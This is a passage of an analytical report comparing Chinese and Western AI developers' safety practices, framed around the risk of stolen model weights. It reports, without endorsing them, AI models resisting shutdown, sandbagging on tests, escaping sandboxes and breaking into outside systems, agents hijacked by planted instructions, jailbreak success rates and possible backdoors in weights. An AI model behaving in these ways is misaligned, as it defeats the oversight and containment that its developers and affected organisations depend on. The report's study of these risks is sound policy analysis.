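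The Uber case alone shows only that one company can hire someone who stole a rival's secrets and also neglect safety. A better sample would include companies that took a rival's secrets and had no serious accident. One candidate is Zoox, another self-driving car developer, which settled a lawsuit from Tesla in 2020 and admitted that some employees it had hired from Tesla brought documents with them. Researchers would need to know how carefully Zoox and the companies that stole nothing tested their cars.

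## What have Chinese AI developers promised and done about safety?

How Chinese AI companies treat their own models is better evidence of how they would treat a stolen one than the distillation allegations are. Until recently they published little that an outsider could judge. Thorbecke's Bloomberg column about Chinese developers, *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, only 3.6% of which came with a safety report from the developer. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) gives a more favorable figure from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, which found that five of China's ten leading developers had reported safety results with at least one release in the past year.

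Both figures measure what companies publish, and a company could test its models thoroughly without publishing the results. But if a company publishes nothing, outsiders can judge it only by its promises and legal duties, which are not good evidence of what it does.

### Voluntary commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. Two more, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later. Each of the original 16 promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state which risks the company considered intolerable and how it would test for them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the thresholds it had set.

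Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers in October 2025, eight months after the deadline, that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled these commitments. Their article, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, also describes compliance worldwide as "patchy", so Chinese companies were not the only ones to fall short.

The finding may well still have held at the end of 2026. In her December column, Thorbecke credits Z.ai with security reviews before a major release but doesn't mention a published framework with thresholds, which the company had promised in Seoul. This is weak evidence, since a newspaper column could easily leave out a policy document.

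Many more Chinese companies signed a domestic version of the Seoul commitments. In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released commitments from 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The alliance is part of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. According to AI Frontiers, the text closely mirrored the Seoul commitments. Companies renewed the domestic commitments in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not take part.

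DeepSeek's absence was conspicuous because it was probably the best-known Chinese developer at the time. But whether a company signed has been a poor guide to what it did afterward. Z.ai signed in Seoul and missed the deadline. DeepSeek skipped the second round in Shanghai but later paid outsiders to test whether one of its models could escape human control.

The companies renewed their commitments under the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called its emergence "a pivotal moment". CnAISDA's leaders include the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and it links existing institutions such as Tsinghua University and CAICT. But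 the same three researchers reported in their October article that it had no dedicated staff or budget and mainly represented China in international discussions. It therefore could not check whether the companies kept their commitments.

### Registration and testing

Chinese companies also have binding duties, mostly under the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that these duties depend on whether a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China. If it does, it may have to file the service with regulators and complete a security assessment before launch. Regulators can inspect its training data, the labels workers attached to that data, and its algorithms. After launch, the company must control the content its service produces, protect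 users and label AI-generated material.

Chan's *China is scared of AI* reports that most new public-facing models must pass a battery of tests before release. The government wants to prevent deepfakes of political leaders and "wrong" answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, and it also worries about chatbots that make users dependent or harm children. According to Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26*, Communist Party definitions of safety make up a substantial part of the tests set by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that China's first national standards on AI security also address current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

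These tests could still make a company better at safety in general. The company has to build test sets, keep records of its training data and show an official that the model refuses the requests it should. It could use the same methods for questions about weapons. But a model could probably pass without anyone checking whether it would try to avoid being shut down or help a user make a virus.

The duties also apply only to public services. A company would have nothing to file for a stolen model it used only for its own research, or for a powerful model it built itself and has not released. Zhao points out that Chinese rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a lab during training, and that in the United States such a role is only a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

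CAICT runs a separate set of tests that goes further. In February 2026, it expanded its safety benchmark to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these areas. CAICT has usually published results without naming the models, but in July 2025 it named the companies when it rated two of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu high-risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

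### Three versions of the national framework

Chinese officials have written about loss of control since at least 2024, mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a national standards committee, publishes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The framework is not binding, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested it could preview future standards and perhaps regulations. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, describes the first two versions. The third is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

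| Version | What TC260 wrote about loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power |
| 2.0 (September 2025) | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control became a governing principle |
| 3.0 (September 2026) | Models had reportedly resisted shutdown, hidden their abilities from testers and broken out of test environments |

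The biggest change in version 3.0 is that TC260 now treats loss of control as something that has begun to happen. It cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled their shutdown scripts, and of others that deliberately performed worse once they detected a test. It also describes models that broke out of isolation to improve their test scores and then entered real outside systems. TC260 names no company, but this closely matches the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the preface, it warns that AI systems have begun to improve themselves, and that people might not be able to control the speed or direction of that improvement.

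TC260 also wrote that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and that no developer can send a fix to every copy. It lists the theft of weights among the risks to computing infrastructure. But it calls the development of AI the "first priority", and in the same list of risks it complains about countries that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software.

Biological misuse has received less attention. The first two versions warned that AI could help non-experts obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that China's official white paper on arms control discussed AI in connection with dual-use chemicals but not nuclear or biological weapons. The regulator has since flagged biological risks from AI alongside loss of control, according to the headline of a September 2026 brief in *AI Safety in China*.

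Some of this is turning into rules. In May 2026, China's internet regulator and two other government bodies issued a policy on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The Standard's version of the same Reuters story, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that the policy requires developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. If regulators enforce the standard, Chinese developers will have a legal duty that directly addresses loss of control, at least for agents.

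### What Xi meant by "loss of control"

In the opening speech of the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control and used the Chinese term for loss of control, *shikong*. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. He had given a similar warning in January about future technologies in general.

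Arcesati did not think the speech showed that China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intended. "Control" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal suggested a broader concern with preserving human judgment and power.

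Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group noticed that Xi gave safety a prominent place, whereas earlier leaders' speeches had mentioned it near the end or in passing. She thought the change might be strategic or opportunistic, since Chinese models were approaching the frontier and a country that wants to lead on AI has to show foreign audiences that it shares their concerns.

TC260's third framework, published two months later, is some evidence against the narrowest reading, because its examples are of models disobeying the people who run them and have little to do with censorship or foreign chips. The officials who write the standards, at least, understand loss of control much as Western researchers do.

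Chinese AI developers may not think safety is urgent. Chan writes that Chinese companies and policymakers believe AI is a long way from rapidly improving itself, partly because Chinese developers have limited computing power. In a report summarised by Concordia AI, a major state-affiliated think tank similarly ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. A stolen American frontier model might be more capable than anything Chinese developers had planned for.

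One reason to expect more care, according to Thorbecke, is that the party is obsessed with control and has little to gain from autonomous machines that could threaten its grip on power. I find this fairly convincing as a motive. But developers can want to control a model without knowing how, and American developers who also want control have lost it in tests.

### Shanghai AI Lab's yellow and red lines

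The most detailed Chinese safety framework comes from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute that trains its own models. The lab published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. The framework sets two thresholds for each kind of risk, such as help with biological weapons or a model copying itself. The yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses the red line, which marks intolerable risk, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

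This is close to what the Seoul signatories promised. The lab also used software from Britain's AI Security Institute to test Chinese and foreign models against its thresholds, and it published the results. AI Frontiers called the work a significant step because Chinese evaluators had previously paid little attention to strategic deception or to biological and chemical weapons.

However, the lab can't make anyone else stop at a red line. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo found little public evidence that the lab has legal power to demand proprietary models from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek before release. It also builds models that compete with the ones it evaluates. But according to Concordia AI, TC260 made the lab's director, Zhou Bowen, chair of its new AI safety working group in March 2026, so he may be able to write some of the lab's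 methods into national standards.

### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai gave the clearest example of a Chinese company making a sacrifice for safety. On 14 August 2026 it announced a new model, GLM-5.3, but held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai said it needed two weeks to test and strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments.

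Z.ai had partly caused the problem by deliberately training the model to find software flaws, a skill that both defenders and attackers need. But the model also became much better at building working attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says the company had not intended that second improvement to be so large.

Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. Z.ai did not use the permissive MIT licence it had used for the previous version. ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that the new licence provides for a Z.ai security review of some companies with revenue above a threshold that host the model for others. This gives Z.ai some say over large, law-abiding hosts, but a criminal can download the weights and ignore the licence. Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control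 how people modified or used the model.

Two weeks of hardening can't do much about that, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. The delay was more useful as a head start for defenders, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whatever happens to the model. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But two weeks is a short time to repair that many flaws and get users to install the updates.

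OpenAI and Anthropic were more cautious with their most capable hacking models, which they offer only to organisations that register. On 17 August Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and Hugging Face investigated using the previous GLM model because the guardrails on American models kept them from helping. Z.ai was less careful than its American rivals about releasing weights, but OpenAI had the worse accident in containing models during tests.

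### Steps by other companies in late 2026

In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 model bypassed a sandbox, a restricted test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute. Thorbecke reports that Moonshot later reduced the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot weakened the capabilities themselves, rather than only training the model to refuse, the limit would be harder to remove from a copy, including a stolen one. Someone with enough data and computing power could still train the capabilities back in.

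DeepSeek hired an outside evaluator to test its V4 Pro system for loss of control, according to Thorbecke. Outside testing is more credible than a company's own, provided the company also publishes unwelcome results. DeepSeek has also worked on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. Concordia AI covered that work in a brief of 15 October.

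Tencent went furthest in publishing its results. Its 81-page report on the Hy4 model included independent evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke describes as a first for a major Chinese AI company. Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. It may have kept that version closed for commercial reasons, since Chinese lab leaders told Graylin and colleagues that Alibaba's more closed approach to some models was a business decision.

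ByteDance's step is harder to count as safety work. In August, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) described a new top-level unit that grew out of the company's data team. Most of its listed tasks involve finding, generating and cleaning training data. In October, Concordia AI mentioned a new ByteDance safety department, which may be the same one. It is hard to tell from a department's name who works there or whether it can delay a release.

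All of this is recent, and much of it is known only from the companies' own announcements. But within about four months, five large developers took specific steps, some of which slowed them down or made a product less capable. The claim that Chinese developers do nothing about frontier risks is no longer accurate.

### Safety as compliance

Before these steps, Graylin and colleagues had given a much less flattering account. They reported for the Asia Society after the World AI Conference in July that Chinese frontier labs "generally treat safety as a compliance obligation" rather than a research priority of their own. The labs followed government rules, which they already found burdensome, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Triolo was more optimistic in the same report, but mostly about research institutes and standards bodies. Both could be right, since companies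 can ignore the advice of good safety researchers in their own country.

The later steps don't necessarily contradict Graylin, because companies that care only about compliance would have good reason to prepare for stricter rules. On 1 September a senior official at the internet regulator warned about models that escape their sandboxes and attack real systems. TC260 published its new framework two weeks later, and officials have since announced plans for broader AI legislation. But Z.ai announced its delay before any of these, so regulatory pressure in September can't explain that decision.

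A company's motive for testing may not matter much for ordinary products, because a company that tests out of fear of its regulator still tests its models. The motive matters more for stolen models, because a company that does only what regulators check would have little reason to test a model it was hiding from them. If the government had supplied the weights, regulators might know about the model, but they would also have a reason to keep quiet about it.

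In response to the charge that Chinese developers neglect safety, several people told Graylin that American limits on computing power leave Chinese labs with less for testing and evaluation, and that labs short of resources are more likely to cut corners. They argued that if safety were a real American priority, the United States would let Chinese labs have more chips. The argument has some merit, because thorough testing means running a model many thousands of times on chips that could otherwise serve customers or train the next version.

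The people making the argument also want the chips, and a developer with more of them might use them all for capabilities. Many basic precautions need very little computing power. Writing down thresholds, as the Seoul signatories promised to do, takes almost none, and the same is true of waiting two weeks to publish weights. The shortage could explain why Chinese developers test less thoroughly, but not why Z.ai and the other signatories missed the deadline for a written policy.

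## How do Chinese and Western developers compare when outsiders assess them?

The most detailed outside comparison of American and Chinese developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators, such as whether independent experts test a model before release. Six academics and the founder of an advocacy group then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades into a score out of 4.3. The older scores in the table come from the July edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which covered seven companies.

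| Company | Country | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | China | not graded | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | not graded | 0.33 |

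In 2026 the five American companies averaged 1.78 and the three Chinese companies averaged 0.74. But Elon Musk's xAI scored below two of the Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba. The French company Mistral scored below all three, even though the European Union has some of the world's strictest AI rules. Anthropic came first with only a C+.

Z.ai and Meta each gained 0.26 points over the year. The institute changed some indicators in that time, so gains this small may not mean much. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Z.ai fell from a D to a D- and DeepSeek from a D to an F.

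### Silence or poor practice?

A company can score badly because it takes few precautions or because it doesn't disclose the ones it takes. The Future of Life Institute concedes that its method often can't distinguish the two. The method relies mainly on public documents, plus a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies answered. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to reply.

One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answered the survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful company could reasonably ignore the survey and reject the statement, and it would lose marks for both.

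The reviewers also treated missing information inconsistently. When grading whistleblower protections, some found too little information to evaluate DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the lack of reported retaliation.

The grades for each area show roughly how much this matters. The averages below are rough because the institute published only letter grades, which had to be converted back to numbers.

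| Area | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | All five American companies | Three Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| Current harms | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Safety frameworks | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Existential safety | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Governance and accountability | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Information sharing | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.9 |

The gap between the American and Chinese averages almost disappears for current harms, the area that depends most on how models and products behaved. Z.ai and Alibaba both got a C- there, ahead of Meta's D- and xAI's F. The gap is much wider in areas where a company has to publish its tests and policies to earn marks.

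This looks like good evidence that silence explains most of the difference, but the current harms grades have flaws. They include lawsuits and press investigations, and American companies probably face more of both. Reviewers marked down OpenAI and Google over alleged links between chatbots and suicides, and xAI over sexualised images of minors. A similar scandal in China might never reach a reviewer in Oxford or Montreal. The grades are also biased in the other direction, because companies score higher on one indicator if they stop customers from retraining away a model's safeguards, and that is nearly impossible for a company that publishes its weights.

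Chinese companies give regulators information that they don't publish. The December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited China's binding rules on content labels and incident reports with giving its companies a stronger baseline than Western ones on some indicators. But the July 2026 edition reports that no binding Chinese rule then covered frontier risk assessment. Regulators had not required tests for biological weapons assistance or loss of control, so the private filings probably contain few of them. A company could have run such tests voluntarily without disclosing the results, but it would have had little reason to hide good ones.

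Companies that publish more about safety don't always have better practices. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the American research group METR, singles out xAI's safety framework for its heavy use of numerical benchmarks, which most companies avoid. Yet the institute's reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. They gave xAI's framework a D and gave Z.ai, which had no framework, a D-.

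### The American tests of DeepSeek

Testing the models directly avoids some of these problems, because a tester doesn't need the developer's cooperation to send harmful requests to an open-weight model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has done the most testing of this kind on Chinese models.

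NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. In one set of tests, the models worked as agents in a simulated office, and CAISI tried to hijack them by planting malicious instructions in material they read, such as emails or websites. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or handed over users' passwords.

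In a separate test, CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak. R1-0528 answered 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. This ratio is also about 12, so the two results are easy to confuse. The earlier test measured whether an outsider can turn an agent against its user, while this one measured whether the user can get help with something harmful.

CAISI has a stake in these results. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the findings as proof that "American AI dominates". But CAISI has also published results that don't suit that message. After finding in 2025 that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, it found the following spring that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks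 (CAISI 2026). So CAISI probably reports its numbers honestly, although it chooses what to test and how to present the results.

That report on V4 Pro covered capability and cost but gave no results on hijacking or safeguards. The "12 times" figure covers models from 2025 and only one Chinese company, so quoting it as a fact about Chinese AI in late 2026 overstates the evidence.

### Did newer Chinese models do better?

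CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports tests of a model that Z.ai released in June 2026, about a year after DeepSeek's R1-0528. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events and documents, and selected the best one for each situation. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that kept generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American models.

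The results on misuse were less consistent. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 clearly malicious requests CAISI sent it, such as requests for help with sabotage or evading security software, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building attacks on software flaws, without stating a malicious aim, it never refused, though each task ran up to 300 steps. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

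Part of this last gap comes from how CAISI set up the comparison. It tested the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' separate filters switched on, but it downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without added filters. The results fairly reflect what someone gets by downloading GLM-5.2, but Z.ai may run filters on its own service, which CAISI did not test.

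The setup matters even more for judging theft, because a thief would also get Opus 4.8 without Anthropic's filters. The useful comparison would therefore be between an unfiltered Claude and an unfiltered GLM. CAISI switched off the American models' filters only when it measured capability, so readers can't tell from its published results how much of the American lead on biology questions would remain after a theft.

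Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a similar weakness on hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks or carrying out offensive operations in a simulation. The finding is easier to trust because UK AISI has less of a stake in American dominance. The tests were preliminary and covered only hacking.

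K3 is worse at hacking than the best American models, but still good enough to worry a small company with poor security. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, it got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Moonshot could argue that a weaker model needs weaker safeguards, but it seems to have accepted that K3's hacking abilities were a concern, since it reduced them in a later version.

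American safeguards are better than Chinese ones, but they are not secure. UK AISI has tested leading models since November 2023 and found vulnerabilities in every system, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### What Chinese testers found

Concordia AI, like the American government, has rated Claude and GPT models above Chinese ones. It began publishing a risk monitor in late 2025. The first report scored models from 15 developers around the world on hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. A model gets a high risk score if it combines strong capabilities with weak safety results.

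The Claude and GPT families kept low risk scores in all four areas, which were hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. They were also the only families that consistently scored above 80 in a test with 31 kinds of jailbreak. Risk scores for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax spiked and then fell in the first three areas. Tencent's Hunyuan models became riskier on biology. Grok, from the American company xAI, had the sharpest rise in loss-of-control risk.

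Concordia AI has reasons to favor Chinese developers. It helped a state-backed Chinese lab write its safety framework, and its work depends on access to Chinese companies and officials. Its finding that two American companies had the safest models goes against those interests, so it deserves more weight than the same finding from the US Commerce Department. The monitor's results also match the view of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers that xAI does not belong with the American leaders.

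In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the monitor on 19 July, and in an August update it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that developers became more careless, because capability counts towards the score and a company's score could rise even if its safeguards stayed just as good.

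The tests by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, are less useful for comparing countries, because the one time it named the companies, all were Chinese. CAICT's alliance collects Chinese companies' safety commitments, so CAICT has some interest in showing that those commitments work. Still, it rated two of the models high-risk, which it would have avoided if it only wanted good publicity.

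### Weaker promises from the leaders

The gap between American and Chinese companies could also narrow because the American ones get worse. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model came near a danger threshold. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing regardless of what its rivals did, but under the new one it would consider a pause depending on what they were doing. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky model without similar protections. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios took the institute's index to suggest that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

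In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had also said he would support a pause. But all three made a pause conditional on several leading companies, in both China and the United States, stopping at the same time under terms that each could verify. The condition is understandable, since a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one.

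If a Chinese company stole Anthropic's best model and used it to catch up, Anthropic would have a close competitor that had not paused. Anthropic's own policy would then give it more room to continue development, so the theft could make Anthropic less careful too.

Other weaknesses concern companies' private use of their models, which is probably how a thief would use them too. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after it had been broadly used inside the company. It was the only company to disclose that much about the timing. None of the nine companies had run a controlled experiment on how much its current flagship model would help people cause serious harm.

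### The incidents of summer 2026

The reviewers graded the companies before the most serious known failures, including the July attack on Hugging Face by agents from OpenAI, one of the three highest-scoring companies. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July, about a week after the attack, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches. These were failures of containment and monitoring, which both matter a great deal for a stolen model, but jailbreak tests and published frameworks reveal little about them.

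The companies did respond, in ways that slowed their own work. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI halted some of its training for two weeks in August. OpenAI announced a much wider pause in September, covering its most capable models, after another agent got around its network restrictions. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions.

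No Chinese company is known to have paused training over a safety incident. The closest equivalent is Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3. Chinese developers may not yet have had a failure serious enough to test how they would react, since CAISI put the best Chinese models about eight months behind the American ones in spring 2026. The models that broke out of American tests were among the best in the world at hacking, and a weaker model in an equally insecure test environment might cause no incident.

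### Does disclosure make Western companies look worse?

If one company has 10 serious incidents in a year and discloses eight, while another has 20 and discloses two, a count of public incidents will make the first look four times as dangerous, even though the second had twice as many. The Western companies' bad summer could partly reflect a higher rate of disclosure.

There is some evidence that the public record of incidents at Chinese companies is incomplete. The best-known case of a Chinese model bypassing a test environment, Kimi K3's, came to light because foreigners were testing it, at the British institute. Chinese companies may also report incidents to their regulators without telling the public. Alibaba is a partial exception. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers knew that one of Alibaba's agents had acted without permission, and they credited the company with handling the case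 properly.

But not all of the American disclosures were voluntary. Hugging Face had made the July attack public before OpenAI knew it was involved, and OpenAI could hardly have kept its part secret for long. An incident with an outside victim is likely to come out whatever the developer's disclosure habits. If Chinese models had been breaking into foreign companies on the same scale, some of the victims would probably have noticed. An escape that stays inside a company's own network is much easier to hide, so the public record is almost useless for comparing how often such escapes happen in each country.

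A company that doesn't disclose its safety tests and incidents scores lower in the index, because reviewers can't give marks for tests they never hear about, but its incident record looks better. Someone who relies only on the index will therefore overestimate the gap between Chinese and Western developers, while someone who relies only on the news from summer 2026 may conclude that there isn't one.

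### Who is ahead of whom

Much of the gap is between three companies and everyone else. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.32 in the 2026 index. The other two American companies, Meta and xAI, average 0.99, much closer to the Chinese average of 0.74 than to the top three's average. Being one of those three therefore predicts a company's score better than nationality does.

Those three companies matter most for weight theft, though, because they have had most of the models worth stealing. If Z.ai stole a model from Anthropic, the model would move from a company that scored 2.66 to one that scored 0.88. If Z.ai stole from xAI instead, the model would move to a company with a slightly higher score than xAI's.

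The evidence of a difference is strongest for safeguards against misuse, where American officials and a Chinese research group each ran their own tests and found Claude and GPT models ahead of Chinese ones. The gap is large for biology questions and was very large for jailbreaks in 2025. It has narrowed for hijacking, at least for Z.ai. Leading American developers also do far more publicly verifiable testing for dangerous capabilities, and their Chinese rivals are unlikely to be doing as much in secret.

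At least some of the gap in safeguards probably reflects priorities that Beijing could change. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, which would fit a company focused on what its own regulators check.

There is no good comparison of how well Chinese and Western developers contain their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have had worse known failures than any Chinese company, but they were also running more capable models and disclosing more about them. A thief who ran a stolen model would also have to contain it. If the companies that built the models couldn't do that reliably, a less experienced operator would probably find it even harder.

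## Who inside a state would run a stolen model?

How carefully Chinese developers treat their own models matters here only if one of those developers ends up running the stolen copy. The hackers who take a model's weights could pass them to an army, a laboratory or a private company, and the recipient's habits would then matter more than the hackers'. The Soviet Union divided the work this way when it collected Western technology in the 1970s and 1980s, and a defector's papers describe the system in detail.

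### How Soviet industry ordered stolen technology

Vladimir Vetrov was a KGB colonel who evaluated stolen technology. In 1981 he began working for French intelligence under the code name Farewell and gave it 4,000 KGB documents. *The Farewell Dossier*, a 1996 article by Weiss in the CIA's journal, explains that a KGB unit called Directorate T handled scientific espionage and that its operating arm, Line X, did the stealing. Other bodies told them what to steal.

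The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes how the Soviet Union acquired this technology. Design bureaus in 12 industries sent requests to the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons production. The commission listed the requests it approved, set a spending limit for each, and divided them among the KGB, military intelligence and at least four other agencies. A state committee for science then processed what the agencies collected and monitored how well industry absorbed it. In the early 1980s, the electronics ministry wanted an American machine for testing memory chips. Collectors obtained one, and Soviet engineers copied its design, which saved them several hundred man-years of work.

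The Pentagon estimated that collectors filled about a third of more than 3,500 requests each year. Weiss writes that Line X filled two-thirds to three-quarters of its requests. The two figures may be compatible, because collectors kept pursuing the requests they had missed, so they would eventually fill a larger share than they did in any one year. The military's research projects used only about half of the hardware and a fifth of the documents that collectors brought home.

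Every year the commission reported to the Soviet leadership on how many documents and samples it had received, how many requests the collectors had filled and how many roubles industry had saved. An official judged by those numbers would have wanted design bureaus to use stolen items quickly, and would have had much less reason to ask whether the items were safe.

### Did the recipients test what they received?

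Soviet engineers used stolen technology partly to avoid doing their own research and tests. The Los Angeles Times (1985) quoted the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, as saying that Western technology helped about 5,000 Soviet projects a year and let engineers skip or greatly shorten research stages in 27% of them. American analysts also believed that stolen test reports spared Soviet designers lengthy tests. Skipping tests is sensible with a machine part, which behaves the same way in either country, but it would be riskier with an AI model that the recipient planned to retrain, because retraining could change the model's behaviour.

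The CIA sabotaged some of the products the Soviets were buying, which showed how well the Soviets inspected them. In January 1982 Weiss, then on the White House's National Security Council staff, proposed feeding Line X altered products that would seem genuine but fail later. He writes that faulty chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went onto a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. He also claims that the Soviets never detected the programme.

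If Weiss was right, the design bureaus and factories installed stolen products without finding the faults. But he was judging the success of his own idea, and the CIA had designed the products to pass inspection, so this is only weak evidence that the recipients were careless.

Weiss expected that if the KGB learned of the scheme, it would distrust everything Line X collected. A state that steals a model today has the same reason for suspicion, since the developer could have hidden a backdoor in the weights. That would encourage the recipient to examine the model closely, but mostly for signs of foreign sabotage, and a model can also misbehave when nobody has tampered with it.

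### China's hacking contractors

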